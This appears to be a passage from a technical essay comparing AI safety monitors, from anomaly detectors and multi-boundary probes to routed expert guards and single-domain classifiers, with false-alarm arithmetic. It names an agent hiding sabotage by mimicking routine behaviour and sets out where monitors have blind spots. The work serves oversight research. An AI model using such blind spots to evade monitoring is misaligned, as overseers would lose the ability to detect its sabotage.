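In the earlier example, a monitor receives three measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on harmless inputs. Failures of type A, B or C each raise a different measurement by 4. A simple anomaly detector scores an input by its distance from the average harmless input:

distance = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

Only 1% of harmless inputs have a distance above 3.37, so this is the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. At this threshold, the detector catches 82% of each failure type without training on any failures. The linear probe trained on 1,000 failures caught 95% of type A but only 3% of B and 1% of C.

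Now suppose that a type E failure keeps all three measurements close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An AI agent that covers up sabotage by copying its most routine behaviour might produce such failures. The distance detector catches practically none of them, because they are closer to the average than most harmless inputs. A matched detector that flags the inputs nearest the average would catch 99% of type E failures while flagging only 1% of harmless inputs, so they are a blind spot for the distance detector.

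The distance detector also gets worse as the number of measurements grows, because random variation in the irrelevant ones hides the change in the one that matters. The table shows its recall on failures that raise a single measurement by 4, at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Measurements | Recall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 82% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 4,000 | 2% |

With 4,000 measurements, even the probe trained on ten type C failures did better, at 6%.

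### Janssen's limit on all-purpose tests

A different detector might do better than this one, but no detector can be sensitive to every small departure from normal. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proved this for tests of whether data come from a specified distribution. The power of any such test, meaning the chance that it detects a departure (a monitor's recall), is barely above its false-alarm rate except for departures in a limited number of directions.

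One form of the result is an inequality:

M(m − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^A − 1)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, M is the number of mutually perpendicular departures, A is the squared size of each departure, and m is the recall on the one the test detects least often. The right-hand side is a fixed total of detecting power that the test has to divide among the M directions.

Suppose failures shift the measurements by 3 standard deviations, so A is 9, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The right-hand side is then about 80. If a detector catches at least half of the failures in each of M directions, M × 0.49² cannot exceed 80, so M is at most 334. With 4,000 measurements, any detector therefore catches fewer than half of the failures in at least 3,666 of the 4,000 directions. A detector built for one of these directions would catch 75% of the failures in that direction.

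The choice of detector determines which directions it is most sensitive to, whether or not its developers intended this. A detector that raises an alarm if any of the 4,000 measurements exceeds 4.56 also has a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 29% of failures that raise one measurement by 4, compared with 2% for the distance detector. But if a failure spreads a shift of the same overall size evenly over all 4,000 measurements, each rises by only 0.06, and the detector catches barely more than 1% of such failures. Similarly, Janssen notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common all-purpose statistical test, is roughly speaking most sensitive to changes in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures their tests detect best and to choose a test according to the departures they care about.

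For monitors, the theorem leaves several ways out:

- It hardly restricts the detection of large departures. If failures shift the measurements by 4 standard deviations instead of 3, the limit rises from 334 directions to about 366,000.
- More data help against any particular departure. A shift of 0.3 is almost invisible in one conversation, but over 100 independent conversations from the same account it is as easy to detect as a shift of 3 in one.
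- Real failures may occupy only a few directions. The theorem is about departures in general, and says nothing about how many of them correspond to fraud or sabotage.

The theorem also does not favour a bank of monitors over a pooled one. A bank that raises a single alarm is also a test with a total false-alarm rate, so the same inequality applies to it. The advantage of a bank is that the operator can choose which directions get the detection power.

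### Different detectors for different anomalies

The largest comparison of detectors by kind of anomaly is now a few years old. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets of tabular measurements, some of which came from images and text. Real datasets usually mix several kinds of anomaly, so the researchers also built artificial ones. They fitted a statistical model to the normal cases in a dataset, then altered the model to generate one kind of anomaly at a time:

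| Kind of anomaly | Description | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Unusual compared with its nearest neighbours | Local outlier factor (LOF) |
| Global | Far from the normal data as a whole | k nearest neighbours (kNN) |
| Dependency | Each measurement is normal, but the usual relations between them are missing | kNN |
| Clustered | Belongs to a group of similar anomalies | One-class support vector machine |

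The kNN detector scores an input by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. LOF compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Suppose harmless inputs form one dense group, with neighbours about 0.1 apart, and one loose group, with neighbours about 1 apart. An input 0.5 away from the dense group gets a lower kNN score than members of the loose group, but LOF gives it a high score because it is much farther from its neighbours than they are from each other.

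LOF was significantly better than the other unlabelled methods on local anomalies. It did poorly on clustered ones, probably because anomalies in a cluster have each other as neighbours, so their surroundings look ordinary. No unlabelled method did well on all four kinds of anomaly, and none was significantly better than all the others across the 57 original datasets.

On local, global and dependency anomalies, most methods that used labelled anomalies did worse than the best method that used none. On local anomalies, one method that used labels needed them for more than half of the anomalies to match LOF, and the others never matched it. Labels did help on clustered anomalies, where a few examples resemble all the others. Han and colleagues conclude that knowing the kind of anomaly can help more than having some labels. But the best method without labels differs from one kind to another,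 so an operator needs to know the kind beforehand to choose it.

On the original datasets, labels were more useful. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most methods designed to combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best unlabelled method. Ordinary classifiers mostly needed labels for 10% to do the same. With 1% labelled, median AUROC was 0.756 for the combined methods and 0.608 for ordinary classifiers. The labelled anomalies came from the same mixture as the test anomalies, so the results do not show how labels affect detection of new types.

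Anomaly detectors can miss common failures. Many are trained on unlabelled data, on the assumption that anomalies are rare in it. When Han and colleagues duplicated the anomalies six times, the median AUROC of methods trained without labels fell by 16%, while methods that used labels barely changed. If an operator trains a detector on unchecked traffic, the detector may treat a frequent type of misuse as normal. A pooled classifier, by contrast, is most likely to miss rare types.

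Later detectors still do much better on some kinds of anomaly than on others. The method in *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) had an AUROC of 0.987 on global anomalies in a yeast dataset but 0.462, slightly worse than guessing, on clustered anomalies in the same dataset. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) introduced a method that did particularly well on anomalies pointing away from the normal data as a whole. It also had the best average rank on local anomalies that resemble one of the normal classes, but every method tested did much worse on these.

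### When labelled failures make detection worse

The operator of an anomaly detector will eventually find some failures, and may want to train the detector on them. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) showed that this can greatly reduce recall on other types of failure. One of its tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with tops as the normal class and everything else as an anomaly.

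They first trained a method called Deep SVDD on 6,000 pictures of tops. It trains a neural network to place normal inputs close to a central point, and scores a new input by its distance from that point. They then trained a related method, Deep SAD, which also pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre, and gave it 600 labelled pictures of one other class. In a further test they used a mixture of two classes. They set every threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on tops, so differences in recall do not come from a more or less cautious threshold:

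| Anomaly | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
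| Average | 35% | 43% | 51% | 70% |

Labelling shirts raised recall on shirts and on similar clothes, such as pullovers and coats. But recall fell from 92% to 29% on boots and from 55% to 12% on sneakers. Average recall still rose by 8 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the labels helped.

Labelling sneakers did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on how closely the labelled anomalies resemble the normal class. Shirts look much like tops, so the network has to change its scoring a lot to separate them, which disturbs its scores for other clothes. Sneakers are already easy to separate from tops, so the scoring needs little change.

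Training on both classes gave the highest average and restored recall on boots, which supports using varied examples. But recall on trousers, which differ from both shirts and sneakers, fell to 5%. This is lower than with either class alone, although the difference from the 7% with shirts alone is within the variation between runs.

The same happened with attacks on mobile radio networks. Without labels, the detector caught 99% of two types of wideband attack and at most 3% of two types of narrowband attack. After the researchers added labelled examples of one narrowband type, it caught 99% of that type and 93% of the other, but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband types. An operator could run the original and new detectors together to catch nearly all attacks of all four types, but the pair might flag up to 10% of harmless signals.

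How much recall falls also depends on the method. Ye and colleagues repeated the clothing test with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, which flag an anomaly when the copy is poor. With shirts labelled, recall on boots fell only from 98% to 90%, but recall on trousers fell from 59% to 7%.

Other researchers have since found similar effects. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) trained an ordinary classifier on some of the anomalies in a set of coloured digits, and its AUROC on all anomalies was 0.75. A version that used unrelated images in place of real anomalies reached 0.98. For measurements over time, *IMPACT* (2026) varied the number of labelled examples of one anomaly class from 1 to 20 and tested detection of unseen classes. More examples made detection worse on two datasets and consistently better on two larger, more complex ones.

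One possible remedy is to have the detector learn mostly from normal data. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (Roy, Mili and Boker, 2026) proposes a method that alternates between learning the structure of normal data and using a few labelled anomalies to adjust the boundary between normal and abnormal. The aim is to use the labels without tying the detector to the types of anomaly they cover.

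### Rare attacks on computer networks

The best-known early example of neglected failure types comes from network security, where researchers have long used both anomaly detectors and classifiers trained on known attacks. In 1999, the organisers of the KDD data-mining conference held a contest to classify network connections as normal or as one of four classes of attack. Elkan (1999), in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*, published the winner's results on 311,029 test connections:

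| Class of attack | Share of training data | Share of test data | Put in the right class | Called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (overloading a machine) | 79.24% | 73.90% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| Probing (scanning for weaknesses) | 0.83% | 1.34% | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Remote-to-local (an outsider gains access) | 0.23% | 5.20% | 8.4% | 89.7% |
| User-to-root (a user gains full control) | 0.01% | 0.07% | 13.2% | 73.7% |

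If any attack label counts as an alarm, the winning program had a pooled recall of 91.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Its macro recall was only 55.5%, because it missed most attacks in the two rarest classes, the ones that let an attacker into a machine.

The contest's scoring already gave these classes extra weight. The penalty for calling an attack normal was four points for remote-to-local attacks, three for user-to-root, two for denial of service and one for probing. The winning program still called about nine in ten remote-to-local attacks normal, although it recognised 1,360 of them, compared with 95 for a simple program that copied the label of the most similar training example.

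Rarity was probably not the only reason. The test data had a different distribution by design, with remote-to-local attacks more than 20 times as common as in the training data. Some of the missed attacks may therefore have been unlike anything in the training data. Some may also have looked like normal traffic in the recorded features, in which case an anomaly detector would miss them too. The contest did not include matched detectors, so we can't use its results to separate these causes.

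Sabhnani and Serpen later used a different learning algorithm for each class of attack. This makes sense if the classes differ in shape the way the anomalies in ADBench do, since one algorithm may suit a tight cluster of attacks and another a scattered group. But using several algorithms can't supply training examples of attacks that appear only in the test data.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a shift towards more detailed evaluation and notes that several newer network-security datasets report results for each attack category.

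### Malware detectors specialised by type

Malware researchers have tested specialised detectors more directly. *Ensemble Learning for Low-Level Hardware-Supported Malware Detection* (Khasawneh, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2015) studies detectors built into a processor. These detectors use low-level signals from running programs to prioritise which ones a slower but more accurate software detector should examine.

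The researchers tried detectors specialised by type of malware, and ensembles, which combine the outputs of several detectors. Some ensembles combined general detectors that used different features, and others combined specialised detectors with general ones. These designs caught more malware than a single detector and had less than half its false-alarm rate, so using several detectors need not increase false alarms. Because the comparison covers both specialisation and combination, it does not show how much of the improvement came from specialisation.

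*2SMaRT* (2019) puts a router in front of its specialised detectors. The router sorts a program into one of five classes: harmless, virus, rootkit, backdoor or trojan. A second stage then applies the model that works best for the suspected class of malware.

### Pooling kinds of normality

The examples so far pool many kinds of failure, but an anomaly detector can also pool many kinds of normal data, which causes a separate problem. In factory inspection, a normal screw looks nothing like a normal carpet, so developers must choose between one model per product and one model for all products.

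Suppose a factory takes one measurement of each item. Normal readings average 0 for product 1 and 10 for product 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the factory makes equal numbers of each, the overall average is 5. A detector that uses distance from this average as its anomaly score would give the lowest possible score to a reading of 5, even though that reading is 5 standard deviations from either product's average.

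A more flexible shared model can avoid this mistake by learning that normal readings form two groups. It would then flag a reading of 5, but it would still accept an item of product 1 with a reading of 10, because that is normal for product 2. To catch this defect, the model also has to be given the product type or infer it. A factory has this information, so it can use separate models without a router.

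*Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) describes several models that each handle multiple product classes. UniAD (You et al., 2022) was followed by HVQ-Trans (2023) and DiAD, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. HVQ-Trans keeps product classes distinguishable in its internal features, which should reduce the risk of accepting a defect in one product because it would be normal in another.

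A new product may have few normal images to learn from, which is one reason to share a model across products. Recent methods make this less of a problem for separate models. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) tested its method on single products from MVTec-AD, a standard set of factory images. The method scored 92.6% with one normal training image and 96.3% with eight, compared with 84.1% and 92.2% for PatchCore, an older method. A factory can therefore build a fairly good detector for one product from a handful of normal images and no defective ones.

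Operators of AI monitors face a similar choice. Reading a patient's list of medicines is normal for a hospital assistant but suspicious for an agent that books flights. A shared anomaly detector that does not know the agent's job may accept it in both cases. A detector fitted only to flight bookings would flag it, but would also raise false alarms whenever the agent's legitimate work changed, much as MOOD's distance detector did on harmless conversations in Swahili. The operator usually knows each agent's job, so separating monitors by job is easier than separating them by failure type.

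### Detecting a failure without identifying it

Identifying the type of a failure can be harder than detecting it. In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, Dória and Campos (2026) measured both on Linux computers, using data from an experiment that deliberately inserted faults into the kernel and recorded 371 measurements every second. The failures fell into five types: crashes, hangs, and problems with the processor, memory or kernel.

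Their detector works as follows:

1. For each failure type, choose a small set of measurements that indicate it, using past failures.
2. Every second, calculate how far each measurement is from its average in healthy runs, in standard deviations.
3. For each type, take a weighted average of these distances.
4. Raise an alarm if the highest of the five averages stays above a threshold for five seconds.

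The type with the highest average at the time of the alarm is the first guess at the diagnosis.

Dória and Campos developed the detector on a workload that mainly used the processor, then tested it on two workloads that stressed the disk and the memory. They kept the chosen measurements and weights, but used healthy runs from each new workload to set the new averages and thresholds:

| New workload | Failures detected | Detected failures given the right type |
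|---|---|---|
| Disk | 41 of 45 (91.1%) | 14 of 41 (34.1%) |
| Memory | 47 of 50 (94.0%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |

False-alarm rates stayed below 1%. On the original workload, the detector had caught 95.2% of failures, and a separate classifier had identified the type of every one it caught. The change of workload therefore harmed detection much less than diagnosis. The researchers' explanation is that most failures stress the system in some recognisable way, but the pattern that distinguishes one type from another depends on what the computer is doing. Under the disk workload, for example, kernel and processor failures were mostly mistaken for memory-related ones.

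These were new workloads with familiar types of failure. The researchers also withheld each failure type from training in turn, but tested only diagnosis. The classifier got all 42 cases wrong because it had learned only four types and could not name a fifth. Dória and Campos think a new type might still trigger the alarm, and they recommend reporting it as an unclassified anomaly instead of forcing it into a known category.

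Past failures determined which measurements the detector uses, so it is also not a pure anomaly detector. In effect, it is five monitors, each for one type of failure, that score departures from normal and share one threshold. An alternative that looked for departures from forecast values caught 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. Choosing measurements based on past failures may therefore have helped, although the two methods differed in other ways.

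## Designs between one monitor and many

The Linux failure detector, with its five scores and one shared threshold, is neither a pooled monitor nor a bank of independent ones. Many other designs share some parts between failure types and keep other parts separate:

| Design | Shared | Kept apart | Cause of neglect it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a score per category | Nearly the whole model | The last step, the labels and, if wanted, the thresholds | Average loss, too simple a detector |
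| Model that reads a written policy | The whole model | The instructions | Few examples |
| Probe with several boundaries | The activations and the verdict | The boundaries | Too simple a detector |
| Router with experts | The router | The experts and their training targets | Conflict, average loss |
| Monitor for one domain | Everything within the domain | Everything outside it | Conflict, average loss |

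### One model with a score for each category

Iris Content Guard, a chat-log classifier from Ovalle and colleagues, runs each conversation through one network, then calculates 14 scores for the request and 14 for the response. Each score is in effect a linear probe with its own direction, and all of them use features that the network learned from every category.

In the earlier example with three measurements, three such scores could each use one measurement. With a common threshold of 2.71, at least one score would exceed the threshold on 1% of harmless inputs, and together the scores would catch 90% of every type. The single linear score caught 1% of type C, or 49% after reweighting.

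The labels are harder to get right, because many are missing. Suppose a developer has 900 failures labelled A, 90 labelled B and ten labelled C. If every missing label counts as a "no", the score for C is trained on ten failures as positive examples and 990 as negative ones, even though some of the 990 may also involve C. Training could then reduce the loss by keeping the score for C low on anything harmful.

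Ovalle and colleagues avoided this with five rules:

1. A harmless conversation counts as a "no" in all 14 categories.
2. A harmful conversation counts as a "yes" in each category that the labellers recorded.
3. It counts as a "no" in at most one other category, which must be unrelated to the recorded ones. The researchers call this a "far zero". Two categories are related if conversations often violate both.
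4. No category receives more far zeros than it has positive examples.
5. Training ignores every other combination of a harmful conversation and a category.

In the example, the score for C would be trained on at most ten far zeros instead of 990 negative failures. It would still be trained on all the harmless conversations.

The rules covered 60,361 labelled records. For another 106,978 records without labels, a larger model supplied a probability for each category, and Iris Content Guard learned to reproduce those probabilities. This gives rare categories more training data, but it also passes on any blind spots of the larger model, which had learned from an earlier version of the same labelled data.

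With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless items, recall ranged from 61% for chemical weapons to 88% for grooming on requests, and from 86% for violence to 100% for fraud on responses. Recall was above half in every category, so none was a blind spot, although a category could contain a narrower type that the classifier misses. The researchers compared Iris Content Guard with other companies' models but not with a version trained without far zeros, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

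With separate scores, one category's score can also catch a harmful request that another misses. The classifier caught 1,162 of the 1,479 harmful requests when any score could flag a request, and 1,114 when only the score for the request's own category counted. For sexual content, it caught 83 of 96 requests under the first rule and 71 under the second. The difference arose because some of these requests triggered the scores for neighbouring categories such as sex crimes.

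### Monitors that read a written policy

A monitor that gives a score per category still needs labelled examples of each one. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that don't need labelled examples because the operator supplies a written policy along with the text to check. An operator can put all the policies in one prompt, which makes the model a pooled monitor, or run it once per policy, which makes it a bank of separate monitors.

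Writing a policy for a failure type with ten known examples takes far less work than collecting hundreds more. The operator can also change a definition without retraining anything.

The larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, which counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy in the prompt. Its accuracy on individual policies could be much higher. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would score 47%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or the results for each, so the errors could also be concentrated on a single policy.

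Ovalle and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard their own 14-category policy. With 5% of harmless items flagged, the smaller version caught 66% of harmful requests and 35% of harmful responses, compared with 79% and 93% for Iris Content Guard. Much of the difference on responses came from the threshold. The model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a strict threshold discards many correct alarms at once. When it could flag 10% of harmless items, it caught 67% of harmful responses. Iris Content Guard also had an advantage because its developers wrote the policy and built the test. Even so, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught slightly more requests for help with cyberattacks, 75 of 93 compared with 71.

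OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its policy-reading models. Written policies are therefore most useful for types of failure that lack thousands of examples. Applying them also takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal policy-reading model should examine. If those classifiers miss a rare type, the policy-reading model never examines it.

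### Probes with several boundaries

An ordinary linear probe has one flat boundary. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced a probe with K boundaries that raises an alarm if an input crosses any of them:

alarm if wₖ·x > tₖ for at least one k from 1 to K

Here x is a list of features calculated from the activations, and each boundary has its own weights wₖ and threshold tₖ. The training data need only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Training pushes every safe example to the safe side of all K boundaries. It assigns each unsafe example to one boundary and pushes it to the unsafe side of that boundary.

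Boundaries can therefore specialise without type labels. In texts about child abuse, for example, one boundary responded most to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Specialisation was much clearer when the probe included an extra layer that turned the activations into sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. Without this layer, a single boundary often tracked many categories.

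On Ministral-8B, average accuracy over the 14 categories of BeaverTails rose modestly, from 76.8% with one boundary to 82.5% with 40. In a separate test on adversarial attacks, an ordinary neural network with as many parameters as the probe classified inputs more accurately on all three models, for example 92.9% compared with 90.8% on Ministral. Chen and colleagues designed their probe mainly to correct a model's outputs, and it did that better than the network. For detection alone, it doesn't seem to matter much whether the flexibility comes from several boundaries or from an ordinary network.

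Extra boundaries give a probe the capacity to detect a rare type of failure, but common types still dominate the training loss. Chen and colleagues found that many boundaries rarely caught anything during training.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate set of boundaries for each category, creating a bank of typed probes that takes little compute. Extra boundaries often duplicated existing ones when they started in random directions. When they started from sparse features, two boundaries worked best for 12 of 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy was 95–99% on the 13 categories with results, though the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

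The method chose the number of boundaries by measuring how well the unsafe examples separate into clusters, and this measure requires at least two clusters. The result therefore doesn't show that one boundary would have been too few. On a smaller model, two boundaries were clearly worse for some categories. For example, accuracy on child abuse was 83.3% with two boundaries and 93.1% with the best random start, which used five.

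*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also compared probes with one boundary to probes with 16, using their scores to train models to be less harmful. Both kinds reduced harmful answers by similar amounts, so a single direction may carry most of the signal useful for this training.

### RouteGuard: one router and five experts

RouteGuard, from Mo and colleagues, separates the models themselves. The researchers grouped the 15 unsafe categories of GuardZoo, their collection of labelled conversations, into five domains and trained one expert for each. A conversation passes through the system as follows:

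1. The router reads the conversation and names the domains it may violate, such as "agent" and "cyber". If it names none, the conversation passes as safe and no expert examines it. Mo and colleagues call this the null route.
2. Each selected expert lists the violations it finds in its own domain, or answers "none".
3. The system combines the experts' lists. This is the union rule, under which one expert is enough to raise an alarm. If every list is empty, the conversation passes as safe.

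Each expert was trained to answer "none" for harmless conversations and for violations in other domains. The cyber expert, for example, learned to answer "none" for hate speech. In the full system, each expert was a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, and the router had 0.6, 4 or 8 billion.

The researchers also trained experts and pooled models of equal sizes to compare them domain by domain. The figures are F1, averaged equally over the categories in each domain:

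| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Pooled, 0.6B | Expert, 8B | Pooled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Cyberattacks, copyright, sensitive information | 83.7% | 80.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Physical harm, self-harm, mental health crises, animal and child abuse | 78.6% | 73.1% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Hate speech, politics, misinformation, sexual content | 70.7% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
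| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% |

The small expert on agent safety beat the small pooled model by almost 14 points, and even the largest pooled model scored 11 points below the expert. Making the pooled model larger closed most of the gap on physical harm and abuse, and the larger pooled model overtook the expert on hate speech and related subjects. On non-violent misconduct, the small expert was slightly worse than the pooled model.

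Conflict between types is a more likely cause of this pattern than a lack of examples. Agent safety had 629 conversations with no other violation, many more than child abuse or mental health crises. But its standard of harm is unusual. In an example from Mo and colleagues, an agent deletes emails without permission, which is unsafe even though nothing in the text is toxic or illegal. A pooled model has to learn this standard alongside the ordinary ones.

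The physical harm and abuse domain contains the two rarest categories. Because every category counts equally toward the domain's average, these two may account for part of the expert's 5.5-point lead. The paper reports only that average, so the child abuse result is unknown.

### Naming the type and noticing the failure

The complete system improved much less than its best expert did. The last two columns measure how well each system named the categories in unsafe conversations:

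| System | F1, safe or unsafe | F1 on categories, macro | F1 on categories, micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 0.6B | 89.8% | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 88.7% | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Pooled, 8B | 91.3% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 91.5% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

With the small router, RouteGuard was 5 points better on the macro average for naming categories and 1 point worse on the plain verdict. With the large router, it was slightly better on both.

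If a pooled model labels an agent's unauthorised deletion as non-violent misconduct, it has missed the agent safety category, but it still raises an alarm. Much of the experts' improvement therefore probably comes from confusing failure types less often. This helps an operator who sends child abuse and fraud cases to different reviewers, but one who only needs an alarm gains almost nothing on average.

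That average could still hide a large gain on a rare type. The test set contained about 5,160 conversations, with at most about 14 expected to involve only child abuse. If RouteGuard caught all of those and the pooled model caught none, their pooled recall would differ by less than one percentage point.

### Failures that the router loses

If a router sends 90% of type C failures to the right expert, and that expert catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches 81% of type C failures. Because of the null route, the router is also a pooled monitor that decides whether anything is wrong. If it has a blind spot for a type, a better expert won't catch the failures the router misses.

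RouteGuard's results show how large these losses can be. Its reported accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly flagged about 2,770 unsafe conversations with the smallest router and about 2,980 with the 4-billion-parameter one. The experts were the same, so the increase of about 200 came from the larger router. The small pooled model correctly flagged about 2,860, more than RouteGuard did with a router of the same size.

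Mo and colleagues also tried simpler routers with the same experts. F1 on the plain verdict fell to 71% with a router that copied the domains of the most similar training conversations, and was 80–82% with three others.

The researchers also tested whether specialisation helps or whether any five experts would do. They trained five models on all 15 categories, differing only in their random starting points, and trained a router to pick the best ones for each conversation. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, picking two of these general experts gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard did best, and the general experts had barely improved. A better router helps little if all the experts have learned roughly the same things, but specialised experts are useful only if the router can pick the right one.

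### New sources and new domains

Mo and colleagues kept two of GuardZoo's nine sources out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, and used their 6,663 conversations as a separate test:

| System | F1, safe or unsafe | F1 on categories, macro | F1 on categories, micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Qwen3Guard, 8B | 36.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Pooled Llama Guard 3, 8B | 66.1% | 28.9% | 46.4% |
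| RouteGuard, 8B router | 66.3% | 30.4% | 53.0% |

RouteGuard did far better than the pooled model from the same family, even on the plain verdict. But Llama Guard 3, trained as a pooled monitor on the same data, did about as well as RouteGuard on the verdict. The choice of underlying model can therefore matter as much as the choice between pooling and routing.

RouteGuard and Llama Guard 3 had similar F1 scores at different operating points. Their accuracy and F1 scores imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 990 unsafe conversations and RouteGuard about 850, while RouteGuard raised about 300 fewer false alarms. Either one might do better if they were compared at equal false-alarm rates. RouteGuard had a clearer lead in naming categories, at least on the micro average.

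The two sources contained new conversations, but no new categories. To imitate new threats, the researchers introduced the five domains one at a time. For RouteGuard, they trained a new expert for each domain, left the earlier experts unchanged, and updated the router with 20% of the data from all available domains. They fine-tuned the pooled models on each domain in turn, and these models became worse at naming categories. But the router's updates included examples from earlier domains, and the pooled models' updates apparently did not. A fairer test would add the same 20% sample when fine-tuning a pooled model, which might prevent much of the forgetting.

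### Monitors for a single domain

Some companies have built monitors for just one severe kind of misuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers trained its classifiers on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about these weapons. Using synthetic conversations is another way to make up for a lack of real examples.

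In the first of two stages, a linear probe reads the model's activations throughout every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on a small Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Both stages look for the same kind of misuse, so there is no risk of sending a harmful request to the wrong expert, but the probe can still fail to pass it on. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and in tests on recorded jailbreaks the combination did better than either alone.

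In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. People hired to break it spent about 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Focusing on one domain made such thorough testing practical, but all eight questions concerned these weapons, so the 1,700 hours of testing provide no evidence about fraud, sabotage or cyberattacks. The system is also pooled within its domain, and its main results combine all four kinds of weapon.

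A first stage can also sort by topic. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's safeguards start with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and send only the conversations that do to a monitor that uses more compute. Recognising the subject is probably easier than recognising harm, so this kind of first stage may miss fewer failures than one that also has to decide whether anything is wrong.

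Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe is another single-domain monitor. They trained it on more than a million labelled conversation chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the general model Kimi K3, given a written cyber policy, caught 72.7%.

The probe was better than Kimi K3 mainly at finding where the harm occurred. Counting whole conversations, the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The gap was wider at a 1% limit, where the probe caught 80.2% and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%. The probe also had an advantage in this test because the same automated procedure had labelled its training data and the test data.

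On isolated requests, the general models did better when few false alarms were acceptable. With thresholds set for the 1% limit, the probe flagged 2% of harmless cybersecurity questions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.13%, although the probe also caught more of the harmful ones. The better monitor therefore depends on the form of the input, even within one domain.

Alfano and colleagues also gave requests and the model's replies different thresholds, because harmless requests and harmless replies tend to get different scores. They first set a threshold for each kind of chunk separately, then moved both by the same amount until the total number of flagged conversations stayed within the limit. An operator could set thresholds for different failure types in the same way, using any monitor that returns a score for each type.

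The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini also cover only cyber misuse, and they too had to handle several forms of input. Earlier designs that worked on short inputs failed on long ones. A new way of combining token scores fixed this, but the probes generalised broadly only when the training data were also varied.

A single-domain probe is also tied to one model's activations. Alfano and colleagues have not tested their probe on a model that tries to evade it. They expect that a similar probe for biological weapons would need its own training data, policy and tests.

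## What separate monitors cost in false alarms and upkeep

Every monitor in a bank flags some harmless cases, and every one needs its own labels, tests and threshold.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose n monitors each flag a share p of harmless cases, independently of one another. All of them stay silent on a harmless case with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bank's false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

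If ten monitors each flag 1% of harmless cases and their false alarms are independent, together they flag about 9.6%. In a million harmless cases, that is about 96,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for a single monitor.

The increase matters most when failures are rare. If both systems catch 95% of failures in the earlier example, with 1,000 failures among 99,000 harmless inputs, about half of the single monitor's alarms are correct, compared with only 9% of the bank's. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in network security, where even very accurate detectors produce too many false alarms because attacks are rare.

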